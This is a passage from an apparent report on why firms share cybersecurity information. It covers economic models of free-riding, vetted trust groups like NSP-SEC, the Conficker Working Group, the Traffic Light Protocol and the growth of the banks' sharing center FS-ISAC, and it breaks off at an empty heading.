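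Free-riding is a problem even if someone forces the firms to share. Each firm ignores the protection that its spending gives its partner, so the two together spend too little. The problem gets worse when firms choose how much to share. Suppose firm 1 stops sharing while firm 2 still passes on half of what it learns. Firm 2 now receives nothing, so it goes back to spending $100. Firm 1 gets $50 worth of protection from that and has to spend only $50 itself, a quarter less than before. Firm 2 is getting nothing in return, and even a trivial cost of sharing would make it stop too. Both firms would then be back at $100. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms left to themselves will share nothing. (The proposition as printed has an inequality the wrong way round, but the text is clear that a firm's costs rise with its own sharing.)

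Firm 1 withholds information because helping its partner would lead the partner to spend less on security, which would leave the partner with less to share. Real companies can rarely watch each other's budgets closely enough to reason this way, so this motive is probably weaker than ordinary ones the model leaves out, such as fear of leaks.

### Sharing between competitors

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, add customers and prices. Two competing firms first choose their security spending, t, and the share of their security information they disclose, s, which lies between 0 and 1. They then set prices. As usual, a firm sells less when it raises its own price and more when its rival does. Security changes the demand for firm 1's product by the amount B₁:

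B₁ = t₁ − kt₂ + d·s₂t₂ − g(s₁, s₂)

Firm 1 attracts customers by spending on security (t₁), but loses some if its rival spends more (kt₂, with k below 1). Customers have more confidence in firm 1 if it receives useful information from its rival (d·s₂t₂). The last term, g, is the business that firm 1 loses through leaks. It grows as firm 1 discloses more and shrinks as the rival discloses more, because the rival also loses customers through leaks.

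Firm 1 has a reason to share even though its own disclosure, s₁, appears only in the leakage term. Sharing makes customers trust the rival's product more, so the rival can charge a higher price, and firm 1 can then raise its own price without losing many customers. Gal-Or and Ghose find that when one firm shares more or spends more on security, the other responds by doing more of both, if k is small enough. Economists call such choices strategic complements. Firms also share more when customers see their products as close substitutes, because they then have more to gain from avoiding a price war. Larger firms share more because extra security pays off across more sales.

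Gal-Or and Ghose find that sharing raises prices but leaves society better off, and that firms share less than they should. An industry body that set its members' sharing and security spending to maximize their joint profits would get closer to the ideal level. If the same body also coordinated prices, customers would buy less and society would be worse off. They therefore want a law that lets such bodies coordinate on security but not on prices, much as the Justice Department allowed in its 2000 letter to the power industry's research institute.

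The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that when nobody is sharing, the benefit of sharing a little is greater than the harm from leaks, which guarantees some sharing. If d is negative, so that a rival's disclosures reduce customers' confidence in firm 1, neither firm shares anything. The model fits companies that sell security products, their main example, much better than it fits water utilities. A local monopoly has no rival whose prices it could influence, so in the model it would share nothing. Water utilities set up a center anyway, so either they had motives the model leaves out or they joined mainly to receive information.

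### Sharing between firms that endanger each other

Hausken (2007), in *Information sharing among firms and cyber attacks*, provides one such motive. His model adds an attacker who decides how hard to attack, which makes each attempted break-in a contest. In the standard form of such a contest, an attacker who puts in effort T against a defense of t succeeds with probability T/(T + t), so extra defense always lowers the risk but never removes it.

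The most important factor in Hausken's model is interdependence, the extent to which an attack on one firm endangers the other. Hausken gives the example of telephone companies, whose networks are connected, so an intruder who gets into one may be able to reach the next. A company that helps another therefore partly protects itself. Both sharing and security spending rise with interdependence. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, note that sharing in this model falls to zero when the firms are not interdependent.

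Hausken also finds that sharing and spending rise with attack strength up to a point and then fall, presumably because defending against an overwhelming attack isn't worth the cost. Interdependence doesn't eliminate free-riding, because each firm still considers only its own share of the benefit.

### Why the models disagree

In Gordon and colleagues' 2003 model, firms that share information spend less on security because they can use what a partner gives them for free in place of their own effort. In Gal-Or and Ghose's 2005 model, they spend more because the shared information attracts customers, and a firm with more customers gains more from being secure. Gal-Or and Ghose get results closer to the 2003 model's when the cost of security depends on how much a firm sells. Sharing then lowers the rival's cost per sale, which lets the rival cut its prices.

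The models also differ on whether competition discourages sharing, which depends largely on how customers react to a break-in. When criminals rob one bank's online accounts, its customers might move to the bank across the street, which then has little reason to help its competitor. Or they might distrust online banking in general, which would hurt both banks. Which reaction is more common is a factual question, and the answer could easily differ between industries.

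Later models have a similar divide. Laube and Böhme describe a 2011 model by Liu, Ji and Mookerjee in which firms share if their data is worth more to a thief when combined, but not if one firm's data can substitute for the other's. In a model by Khouzani and colleagues, firms search for flaws and share what they find only if security is a common good for them. Results also depend on small technical choices. Gao, Zhong and Mei published two models of a government that controls sharing, security spending or both. Government control always makes society better off in one model, but not always in the other.

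Theory alone can't settle these disagreements, and economists have done little to test the models. Laube and Böhme's 2017 literature survey, *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing*, found that many models assume sharing is beneficial, often without evidence.

### A worked example

Free-riding is easier to follow in a model without prices or attackers. Suppose two firms each have one useful report to share in every round. Sharing it costs the sender c = 4 in staff time, legal risk and embarrassment, and the report is worth b = 10 to the other firm. The table shows one firm's gain from a single round.

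| | Partner shares | Partner withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares | 10 − 4 = 6 | −4 |
| Firm withholds | 10 | 0 |

The firm gains 4 by withholding, whatever the partner does. The partner is in the same position, so both withhold and get nothing, although each would get 6 if both shared.

This changes if the firms expect to deal with each other again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a firm puts on the next round compared with this one. It is lower if the firm is impatient or thinks there might not be a next round. If both firms always share, each gets b − c in every round, and the whole stream is worth

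V = (b − c) + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − δ)

Now suppose that one firm withholds once. It saves c immediately. With probability p the partner notices and ends the exchange for good, and the firm loses all the later rounds, which are worth δV today. If the partner doesn't notice, the exchange continues as before. Sharing therefore holds if the saving is no greater than the expected loss:

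c ≤ p · δ(b − c)/(1 − δ)

Dividing both sides by b − c gives

δp/(1 − δ) ≥ c/(b − c)

It's enough to check a single lapse. If the exchange survives, the firm faces the same choice in the next round, so if withholding once doesn't pay, withholding repeatedly doesn't either. Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ c/(c + p(b − c))

If the partner always notices withholding (p = 1), the firm needs a δ of at least 4/10, or 0.4. It needs about 0.87 (4/4.6) when p = 0.1 and about 0.985 when p = 0.01. If the partner can never notice, even a very patient firm will withhold. Undetectable withholding undermines voluntary exchange even when both firms would gain a lot from sharing.

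The more often firms have something to exchange, the easier these thresholds are to meet. Firms that swap threat indicators every day barely discount tomorrow, so δ is above 0.99 and sharing can survive even with p = 0.01. Serious break-ins are much rarer. Suppose a firm has one every five years and gives next year 0.9 times the weight of this year. Its δ from one break-in to the next is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. It would share its account of a break-in if its partner were sure to notice its silence, but not with p = 0.1. Break-ins are also easy to hide, because a partner often can't tell whether a firm is withholding or had a quiet year. The formula therefore suggests that voluntary exchange will work better for indicators than for accounts of break-ins, even ignoring that the accounts are more embarrassing.

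Meeting the condition makes sharing possible but doesn't guarantee it. However patient the firms are, each does best to withhold if it expects the other to withhold. Having one firm commit first may help. In a version of Gal-Or and Ghose's model in which one firm commits to sharing before the other decides, both share more.

Hausken's interdependence can be added to the example by assuming that a fraction r of the partner's benefit comes back to the sender, because a safer partner means a safer connection. The sender's net cost is then c − rb. With these numbers, sharing is worthwhile when r is above 0.4, even in a single round and even if no one would notice withholding.

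### Remedies and what each one changes

Membership rules mostly raise p. A group can check its members' contributions and expel those who withhold, but if it is quick to suspect silence, it will also expel honest members who had nothing to report. Suppose it catches half of those who withhold and wrongly expels a tenth of honest members in each round. Membership is then worth less, and the δ needed rises from 0.57 to 0.67. If the group can't distinguish withholding from having nothing to report, punishing silence doesn't encourage sharing.

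Anonymity lowers c because it makes reporting less embarrassing. It can also lower p, since members can't see who never contributes. A center can avoid much of this problem if its staff know who sent each report but don't tell the other members. The staff then have to be willing to confront members who don't contribute, even though those members help fund the center.

A contribution quota raises p to nearly 1 for anything the group can count, such as the malware samples the Cyber Threat Alliance required. In the example, that lowers the required δ to 0.4, provided someone also scores the quality of what members send, as the alliance does. A quota does little for reports of break-ins, because nobody knows how many a firm should have.

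Subsidies lower c. If someone pays the sender 2 for each report, the δ needed at p = 0.1 falls from 0.87 to 0.71. A payment of more than 4 makes sharing profitable in every round, so p no longer matters. Legal protection for companies that share also lowers c, to the extent that c consists of legal risk.

Gordon and colleagues propose a more elaborate payment. The sharing organization would charge each firm for its partner's actual losses from break-ins and pay it a fixed amount equal to the losses the partner could expect if both firms behaved ideally. To keep its own bill down, a firm would then have to minimize the two firms' combined costs, which in the example is like setting r at 1. If both firms behave ideally, the charges and payments cancel out on average. But the organization would have to verify every loss and know how each firm's spending affects its risk, and it would need this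 information from firms that were already reluctant to report break-ins. Gal-Or and Ghose describe a similar combination of a tax and a subsidy, and acknowledge that a government with enough information to set it correctly could dictate the security spending directly.

A mandate adds a penalty for withholding. It also replaces sharing among peers with incident reporting to an authority. In Laube and Böhme's 2015 model, a firm that reports a break-in pays a disclosure cost q, which includes paperwork and lost reputation. A firm that doesn't report pays this cost only if an auditor finds the break-in, which happens with probability a, and it then also pays a fine S. The firm therefore reports if q ≤ a(q + S), or

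a ≥ q/(q + S)

Without audits, no fine is large enough to make firms report. If the fine equals the disclosure cost, the regulator has to audit half of all firms. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so it would have needed about 40,000 audits.

A fine of 19 times the disclosure cost would reduce that to 4,000 audits. But an auditor can't tell a firm that hid a break-in from one that never noticed it, and Laube and Böhme assume that firms miss a fifth of their break-ins. At the minimum audit rate, a firm that missed one faces an expected penalty of q under either policy, from a one-in-two chance of paying 2q or a one-in-twenty chance of paying 20q. Larger fines with fewer audits put the whole burden on a few unlucky firms, which could be politically hard to defend.

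Even if firms report break-ins, their reports help others only if the authority turns them into useful warnings. Laube and Böhme thought mandatory reporting made the most sense when disclosure costs were low, firms were highly interdependent, and firms detected most break-ins. They found no evidence on how well authorities use the reports, and considered mandatory reporting laws questionable without such evidence.

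Mandates can also distort security spending. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, find that firms with a duty to report spend too much on detecting break-ins and too little on preventing them, although how the regulator enforces the law can shift spending toward prevention. Hausken finds that if a government controls only sharing and sets the requirement at the same time as firms choose their security budgets, it demands an unreasonable amount of sharing and the firms free-ride by spending less on security. If the government sets the requirement before firms choose their budgets, it demands less sharing. If defenses are efficient enough, controlling both sharing and spending works best, though few governments would want to set every company's security budget.

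Small groups raise p because members know one another and are more likely to hear about an unreported break-in. They also lower c, since fewer people can leak a report, but each member has fewer partners to learn from. Suppose that sharing costs a member of a small group 4 in each round, that it receives reports worth 10, and that the others notice half the time if it withholds. It then needs a δ of at least 0.57 to keep sharing. In a large center it might receive reports worth 30, but if the others notice only one time in 20, it needs about 0.75. If the larger audience also raises the cost of sharing to 6, it needs 0.83. In this example, sharing is easier to sustain in the small group, even though the reports each member receives are worth a third as much. But companies outside the group get nothing, and they may be the ones that most need help.

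## Vetted trust groups and the Traffic Light Protocol

Network engineers had learned from experience to work in small groups before economists modeled such groups. In September 2002 the consultant Barry Greene invited engineers at internet providers to join a private mailing list about attacks on their networks, which was named NSP-SEC, from "network service provider". He also planned to hold meetings at industry conferences so that members would know each other in person (Greene, 2002).

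Providers needed such a list because many attacks cross several networks. If thousands of hijacked computers flood a bank's website, the bank's provider can deal with the traffic only as it arrives, while the providers where it starts can cut it off. An engineer who notices the flood at 3 a.m. may therefore need someone at a competitor who will answer the phone. In a message that Morrow (2025) quotes, Greene thanked Chris Morrow, an early member, for sharing details of attacks and trusting competitors not to abuse them.

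### Entry by vouching

NSP-SEC's rules require at least two members to vouch for an applicant, and one of them has to work for a different employer. The moderators then send the applicant's details to the whole list, and members have 48 hours to object. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures*, a 2018 study, describes other groups, some of which require no further vouches after a nomination and some of which require two or three.

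NSP-SEC grants membership to individuals, not companies, and periodically checks members again because an engineer who changes jobs may no longer be able to stop an attack. FIRST, the association of incident response teams, mostly admits whole teams and, as of 2014, never re-examined them. *Scalable and Accepted Methods for Trust Building in Operational Communities* (Ferette, 2014) found that FIRST's mailing lists carried little sensitive information because teams didn't know who else was reading. NSP-SEC members trusted each other more, but that trust didn't automatically extend to their employers.

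Members also have to help stop attacks. On the application, engineers state whether they log into a router to stop an attack or call someone who does. The rules discourage people from joining just to read, and members should acknowledge what they have done, in private if their employer or the law prevents them from posting. This addresses free-riding better than a quota of reports, because even an engineer who has seen no attacks can block one that someone else has reported.

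The rules forbid members to forward messages to anyone, even a colleague, without the sender's permission. Ferette points out that this can conflict with the duty to act, because stopping an attack may require telling somebody about it. A majority of the moderators can remove a member, but the member first gets 72 hours to answer an anonymous summary of the complaint.

Ops-Trust grew out of NSP-SEC. According to *Who, What, Where, and How* (Kristoff, 2019), an insider's account, Ops-Trust's founders wanted to keep NSP-SEC's strong vetting but admit people from outside the network providers and drop the limit of two members per provider. Ops-Trust became a collection of separate groups, only a few of which Kristoff considers useful. The software that runs the groups developed into a portal called Trident. According to Trident's *Trust Group Member Activities*, anyone who vouches for a newcomer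 must confirm that they have met the newcomer in person more than once, trust them to take action, and are willing to "share membership fate with them". If the group expels the newcomer for a leak, it may expel the voucher too. This should make people careful about whom they recommend, but it also gives them a reason to keep quiet about a friend's leak.

These measures did not prevent every leak. Kristoff (2010) acknowledged on a public mailing list that members had copied a few NSP-SEC messages to outsiders. He also said that people often did the most sensitive work in even smaller groups or one to one. Trident's manual mentions two practitioners who thought trust starts to weaken at about 100 members, and Ops-Trust has many times that number.

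### The Conficker Working Group

In late 2008 a worm called Conficker began infecting Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. By January 2009 roughly 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) describes how volunteers tried to contain the worm. The Department of Homeland Security paid for the report, which relies on interviews with 15 of the group's members. They also reviewed the draft, so the report is largely the group's view of itself, although a fairly candid one.

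The Conficker worm let its author control millions of computers without relying on a fixed address that defenders could block. Every day, each infected computer calculated the same list of 250 random-looking domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The author could calculate the list in advance, register any one of the names and leave new software there. Researchers who reverse-engineered the worm could calculate the list too, but to keep the author out they had to register or block all 250 names every day, for as long as any computers remained infected.

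The security company FireEye had tried this in late 2008 against Srizbi, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. FireEye kept it up for about two weeks, until the cost became too much and the criminals regained control. With Conficker, researchers at first paid for the domain names themselves and registered them by hand. In late January 2009, T.J. Campana of Microsoft asked for help from Rodney Joffe of Neustar, which ran the .biz domain. Joffe persuaded ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, to waive its fees, which ICANN said nobody had asked it to do before.

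The people who became the group's leaders met on February 3 and 4 at an Atlanta conference on threats to the domain name system. Neustar, Verisign and Afilias managed all five domain endings that the first version of the worm used, so three companies could block most of the names. A second version had added three more endings, including China's .cn, and the Chinese authorities agreed to help sooner than the group expected. When Microsoft announced the effort on February 12, the group had already registered every name for the next ten days.

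The report lists 30 member organizations, including competing antivirus companies, universities, network companies, Facebook and the information technology industry's sharing center. The group directed the domain names it held to servers that recorded which infected computers contacted them. It stored the records at Georgia Tech because the companies trusted a university more than they trusted a competitor.

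The worm's author evidently noticed the group's work. A new version appeared around the beginning of March, and from April 1 it would generate 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 country domain endings. The group had under three weeks to persuade the registries to cooperate, and some of them needed a court order or had never dealt with security researchers. Most agreed. The mailing list grew to at least 300 people, too many to make decisions, so the group split into six subgroups, including one for leadership and one for analyzing the worm.

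The group also made mistakes. In March members failed to register two or three domain names (the report gives both figures), and more computers updated to the new version. Nearly a million eventually did. But on April 1, when the news media had warned of a possible catastrophe, the group blocked all the names and nothing happened.

Nearly everyone interviewed was partly right in thinking that the group had kept the author from controlling the infected computers. The blocking held for the millions of computers with older versions, but the new version could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another, without using domain names. In April the author used this to install a spam program and fake antivirus software. Nobody has established what the author intended to do with the computers with older versions, so it is hard to say how much damage the group prevented.

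Remediation, or cleaning the infected computers, went so badly that members called it an "absolute failure". A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million computers were still infected with its older versions. The group's servers recorded those computers' addresses, but someone then had to contact each internet provider, and the provider had to persuade its customers to act. Members reached providers through whoever they happened to know. Companies could earn money by cleaning the computers of one provider's customers, but nobody would pay to clean up the whole internet. Many owners also had counterfeit copies of Windows, which they were less likely to update.

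Relations with the US government were poor too. Staff from US-CERT, the national response team, joined the mailing list only in mid-March, a month after the public announcement. Law enforcement agencies from several countries read the lists but contributed nothing formally. Most members who discussed the matter said the government took information and shared none in return, except through personal friends. Some found their research copied word for word into classified briefings without credit. This was risky because an official who saw both versions could mistake the copy for independent confirmation. The government did help indirectly by funding SRI International, the research institute that produced some of the most important analysis of the worm. In May 2009 President Obama criticized the "disorganized response to Conficker", and the group's members took this to refer to federal agencies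 rather than to them.

### Volunteers during the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic led to two much larger volunteer efforts in March 2020, when criminals were sending fraudulent emails about the virus and hospitals had little time for computer security. One of them, the CTI League, vetted its members as the older groups had. Within weeks it had more than 1,400 volunteers in 76 countries, who warned hospitals about flaws in their systems and asked internet companies to take down malicious sites. It also had a team tracking disinformation about the pandemic, which was much more contested than removing fake login pages.

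The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition let almost anyone join its discussions and attracted over 4,000 members. Its volunteers checked the domains and addresses that people submitted and published a free blocklist, whose value researchers later measured. The coalition could be this open because it mainly shared indicators. A hospital would have been unwise to describe an ongoing break-in to such a large group of strangers.

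### The costs of informality

Groups that admit people through friends exclude anyone without friends in the group. One researcher who joined the Conficker effort over a month late told the Rendon Group that at first "nobody invited us". Another member estimated that 80 to 90% of the names would be the same in any similar effort. Kristoff describes NSP-SEC as a bit of a "boys club" with feuds and infighting.

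In 2010 Pitcock suggested on a network operators' mailing list that security people consider being more open. Another member asked how it would help to announce publicly where a new attack was coming from. Streiner added that senders need to know their information will reach people who can act on it and will keep it confidential. These are good reasons for secrecy during an attack, but they don't justify leaving out a small provider because nobody has met its staff. Members of the small groups who also belong to a sector center can pass on general lessons there, which helps a little. The two models have also become more alike. The 2022 membership rules of REN-ISAC, the universities' sharing center, include a section on "Vouching, Dissent, and Reproach".

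Volunteer groups also depend on a few people who have other jobs. The Conficker group's members worked nights and weekends, and several told the Rendon Group that burnout had been a serious problem. They recommended hiring two or three staff to check the daily lists and track tasks. One member said the security community had already failed to handle two such threats at once. Zeus, a program that stole banking passwords, had grown partly because everyone was working on Conficker. Kristoff blames mismanagement for much of what went wrong at Ops-Trust and complains about the "kings, queens, and key holders" of such groups.

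Nobody outside the groups holds them accountable. The Conficker group took down suspicious domains without a court order or any regulator's approval. It sometimes shut down legitimate websites by mistake, though it apparently restored them promptly when their owners complained. The report describes the error rate as surprisingly low. Still, the owners depended on the good will of people they had never heard of. The group also could not discipline volunteers for missing a domain name, because they could leave.

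The legal position was also uncertain. Six years before CISA 2015, some members worried that antitrust law might apply to competitors who cooperated against a threat. Others feared that helping the police would draw them into a court case over how they had handled evidence. Joffe complained that laws against running software on someone else's computer also prevented defenders from sending out a cure. If a group keeps an archive of its messages, a court can demand it. Kristoff calls this the "discovery boogey man", which suggests some skepticism about how often it happens, but lists it among the recurring disputes.

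### The Traffic Light Protocol

A rule against all forwarding is too blunt for most information. The National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre, a UK government body that helped protect critical infrastructure, developed the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of color labels that let the sender choose how widely others could share the information. Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates* dates the protocol to 1999. Response teams in Europe borrowed it, and Stikvoort (2009) adapted it for them in *ISTLP*. In that version, visiting speakers had to leave the room before anyone discussed RED information.

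As more groups adopted the labels, they wrote their own definitions, so a sender could no longer be sure that a recipient elsewhere understood a color the same way. FIRST began to standardize the labels in 2015. Its working group drafted common definitions at a meeting in Seoul in June 2016, and version 1.0 followed that August. That version was still ambiguous about AMBER. The short definition restricted information to the participants' organizations, but the longer text also let participants tell customers.

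Version 2.0, from August 2022, fixed this by adding a stricter form of AMBER and also renamed WHITE to CLEAR. The table gives the current meanings from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | The individual recipients only. They may not tell anyone else, including colleagues. |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know. |
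| AMBER | People in the recipient's organization and its clients who need to know, to protect themselves and prevent further harm. |
| GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through publicly accessible channels. If the sender doesn't define the community, it is everyone who works in cyber defense. |
| CLEAR | Anyone, subject to copyright. |

"Clients" here means people or organizations that get cybersecurity services from the recipient. A national response team's clients include everyone it is responsible for protecting.

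### One report under five labels

The water utility from the earlier example has an intruder in its pump computers. On Monday, its head of security describes the break-in on a call with four counterparts at other utilities and marks the information RED, which means only those four may know it. If one of them doesn't run their utility's firewall, they can't tell the colleague who does to block the intruder's address unless the first utility agrees.

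On Tuesday the utility sends the four a written account marked AMBER+STRICT. They can now show it to people in their own organizations who need it, including the colleague who manages the firewall, but still not to the smaller utilities they help with security. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) says they may use the information to protect those utilities, for example by blocking the address on their behalf, as long as they don't pass the account on.

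On Wednesday, after removing the intruder, the utility relabels its account of the intrusion AMBER and sends it to the Water ISAC. Under the agency's guide, the center's staff may share it with members, but those members may not pass it on to other members. If the label were still AMBER+STRICT, the staff would need permission first. FIRST's definitions are less clear, because under them an "organization" can be as broad as all the members of a sharing body. A sender who cares about the difference should specify who may see the information.

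A large utility that provides security services to a small one may pass on the AMBER account, but according to the guide, it should change the label to AMBER+STRICT so that the small utility doesn't share it further. A small utility that pays a contractor to run its security needs permission to show the contractor an AMBER account, because the contractor is its supplier, not its client. The small utilities that most need help are therefore the most likely to need permission before sharing.

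A week later the utility removes its name and some details, and relabels the account GREEN. Security staff at power companies and banks can now read it, but nobody may post it on a public website. Once the maker of the pump software has released a fix, the utility issues a final version marked CLEAR, which anyone can see. Only the utility can loosen the label. It could also tighten it, but that would do little good once hundreds of people had read the account.

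### What holds the labels in place

The labels are not legally binding. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) promises that federal agencies will follow them when companies or researchers volunteer information, unless this conflicts with "existing law or policy". Someone who forwards a RED message breaks no law by ignoring the label, but risks their reputation, their place in the group and, under Trident's rule, the places of those who vouched for them. These penalties are serious for an engineer who depends on the group, but less so for someone about to leave the industry.

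Members can supplement the protocol with a contract. Ferette reports that the sharing center for European banks used the protocol's colors and also had participants sign a confidentiality agreement before each meeting. With a signed agreement, a victim can sue over a leak if it can prove who was responsible.

A label or private contract generally won't defeat a valid legal demand. FIRST says that the labels have no effect on freedom-of-information laws. Many water utilities belong to cities, so a journalist might obtain the account from one of them even if every page is marked RED. A court could also order a recipient to hand it over, as happened with Carnegie Mellon's Tor research. Version 1.0 advised people to exchange RED information verbally or in person in most circumstances, which leaves fewer records for anyone to demand. Version 2.0 dropped this advice from its definition of RED,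 but the advice is still sensible.

The labels also say nothing about what recipients may do with the information. A security company can charge its clients for protection based on an AMBER report, which NSP-SEC's rules would forbid as commercial gain. Nor do the labels tell a recipient to encrypt a report or when to delete it. Other rules fill some of these gaps:

- The Permissible Actions Protocol uses similar colors to limit how visibly a recipient may act. Under its RED, a defender may search old logs for an attacker's address but may not contact or block it, since the attacker might notice.
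- FIRST's Information Exchange Policy lets a sender specify things like encryption, permitted actions and whether recipients may name the source.
- The Chatham House Rule lets people at a meeting use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else attended.

A sharing group can also write its own rules, as the Frontier Model Forum has done on permitted use for AI developers. Each addition gives senders more control but also gives engineers more to read during an attack. The Traffic Light Protocol probably spread so widely because people can learn it in a few minutes.

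The protocol's simplicity also makes it easy to choose too strict a label. Senders avoid embarrassment by choosing RED or AMBER+STRICT, but defenders who never see the warning remain exposed. Many phishing pages last only hours. If a small utility asks in the evening whether it may share such a page's address with its contractor, and the sender answers the next morning, the page has probably already done its damage. The messages are private, so it is hard to measure how often this happens.

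Senders can avoid much of the delay by labeling parts of a report separately, which both FIRST and the agency's guide allow. The utility could have marked the intruder's address GREEN on the first day and kept the account of its own mistakes RED. It could also have added a sentence letting recipients share the report with the contractors who run their security. The agency's guide includes wording for this, with an optional condition that contractors may not use the information for their other customers.

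## How the banks' sharing center grew and what sustains it

Groups like NSP-SEC work because their members know one another, which also keeps the groups small. The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) has more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries, and most of their staff will never meet. FS-ISAC has to persuade these strangers to share information and find someone to fund the work.

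### From a few large banks to a global center

More than 50 institutions founded the center in 1999, according to Nextgov's *Treasury to expand info center* (2003), and officials soon held it up as an example to other industries. But it had only about 80 users in an industry of 30,000 institutions, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Announcement of the Next Generation Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center* (2003). In a speech shortly before the announcement, a Treasury official put the number at 56, "albeit 56 of the biggest ones", and said Congress was worried about the center's technology.

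In December 2003 the Treasury bought $2 million of services from the center to pay for an upgrade. The new system would cover physical threats as well as computer attacks, and would send alerts by telephone and fax if the internet failed. The contract also called for more than 16 measures of the center's effectiveness. Basic membership was free, and the other levels cost $750, $10,000 and $50,000 a year. The Treasury described its payment as a one-time expense and expected fees to cover all the center's costs by the end of fiscal year 2005. Bank Systems & Technology's *Banks Strive for Security Awareness with $2M Contract from Treasury* quotes Brian Roseboro, a Treasury official, as saying the center needed better technology to win lasting support from companies.

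A much bigger expansion came after September 2012, when attackers began flooding US bank websites with traffic so that customers couldn't log in. In March 2016 the Justice Department charged seven Iranians over a campaign against 46 financial companies. The attackers often used the same hijacked web servers against one bank after another, so a bank that had been attacked could tell others which servers to block.

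The center's revenue grew from $4.1 million in 2011 to $7.5 million in 2013 and $17.7 million in 2015, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Fs Isac Inc*. The attacks probably contributed, but it's hard to say how much. In November 2014 the council of US bank regulators also recommended that institutions of every size join.

By July 2019 the center had offices in the UK and Singapore and nearly 7,000 member firms, according to FS-ISAC's *CERES Forum Marks One-Year Anniversary With 10th Country Addition* (2019). The current figure is just over 5,000. Part of the drop may come from a change in counting, since the center has a separate category for small US institutions that receive only critical alerts.

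### What members pay and what they get

Siviq's *Fs-Isac Inc*, a copy of the center's 2024 tax filing, shows revenue of $50.9 million, 98% of it from membership and other services. The center reported 113 employees and, in a separate schedule, 33 staff working abroad. It sorts members into nine tiers by size. According to FS-ISAC's *A Global Community Protecting the Global Economy* (2023), dues depend on a firm's exposure to cyber risk, which the center judges from factors such as the firm's assets, revenue and clearing customers. The document doesn't list prices.

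The table combines the voting rules in the tax filing with the benefits that FS-ISAC lists for each tier. The logins are for SHARE, the center's library of alerts and reports.

| Tier, from largest firms to smallest | SHARE logins | Automated feed | Votes for the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Unlimited | Included | Yes |
| 2nd to 4th | 100, 75 and 50 | Included | Yes |
| 5th | 25 | Extra fee | Yes |
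| 6th and 7th | 10 and 4 | Extra fee | No |
| 8th and 9th | 3 and 1 | Not listed | No |

Small banks can be elected to the board but can't vote in board elections. Members in all nine tiers can use the chat system and join exercises, though some exercises cost extra. Only members in the top four tiers can send their security chiefs to a confidential monthly meeting. The center also gives members a way to reach important suppliers during an incident, and a 2025 program with Google speeds up action on scams that members report on Google's platforms.

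### One alert, from submission to exercise

Suppose the bank whose analyst found a computer contacting an intruder's server belongs to FS-ISAC. The analyst enters the server's address and a short account of the intrusion into SHARE. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, which took effect in 2022, other members won't see which bank sent the report unless the bank explicitly agrees. The center's staff can still see who contributes, because the system checks that the sender is a member.

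Software then extracts the address and compares it with earlier reports and commercial databases. An analyst at the center assesses the submission and prepares an alert. If the bank forgot to choose a Traffic Light Protocol label, the center labels the alert AMBER. The center defines AMBER a little more loosely than FIRST does, letting members show the alert to contractors who are bound to keep it confidential. A small bank that pays another company to run its security can therefore act on the alert without first asking permission to share it.

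The alert goes to groups of members that the center selects by region, tier or interest. Banks with the automated feed receive the address in STIX, a standard format for threat data, so their security software can block it without anyone retyping it. Other banks have to read the alert and enter the address themselves. Analysts can discuss the alert in the center's chat system or on a twice-monthly regional call. In an emergency the center arranges a call sooner. In 2025 it introduced calls within hours of the announcement of a major incident.

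The center bases some of its practice scenarios on members' reports, so months later, staff at other banks may work through what they would have done about the intrusion.

The center normally keeps regulators out of the members' channels, although some regulatory staff can join to protect their own agencies' systems. It gives a member's report to a government only with that member's explicit permission. Since 2018 it has run a separate forum, CERES, for central banks and regulators. The center's antitrust rules closely resemble the promises that the power industry's research institute made to the Justice Department in 2000.

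### Ventures that left or closed

The automated feed grew out of an attempt to help firms evaluate threats faster. In 2014, FS-ISAC founded a company, Soltra, with the Depository Trust and Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which processes securities trades. WatersTechnology's *DTCC Partners FS-IAC for Cybersecurity Venture* quotes Soltra's chief executive as saying that a firm needed an average of seven hours to evaluate each threat by hand. Soltra's software, Soltra Edge, let companies exchange threat data in STIX directly between their machines.

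Soltra Edge spread widely but made too little money. By the company's count, more than 2,800 organizations in 75 countries used it. But it had started as a free download, and people familiar with the business told CyberScoop that Soltra struggled to turn it into a commercial product. Soltra's owners, a nonprofit and a company owned by its users, had little experience selling software. In 2016 they announced that they would close Soltra, but that November they sold it to NC4, a security company, according to Intelligence Community News' *NC4 to buy cyber threat intelligence company, Soltra, from FS-ISAC, DTCC*. Charging for the software was always going to be difficult, because members benefited from a common format whether or not they paid for Soltra's version.

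The main center was successful, but the largest banks, which had the most to lose, also wanted a smaller group to do work it didn't do. In October 2016 FS-ISAC set up the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center (FSARC) to study attacks that could endanger the whole US financial system and to work more closely with the government on them. Dark Reading's *New Financial System Analysis & Resilience Center Formed* describes FSARC as the idea of eight large banks. In 2020 it became an independent body that also covers energy companies, according to FS-ISAC's *FSARC to become ARC and expand focus on resiliency of U.S. energy* (2020).

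Another subsidiary, Sheltered Harbor, wrote a standard for keeping a protected copy of customers' account data, so that a bank could still give people access to their money if an attack destroyed its systems and ordinary backups. After about ten years, its board decided to wind it down. FS-ISAC's *Sheltered Harbor* says the standard will remain available to all the center's members.

### Why the banks keep paying

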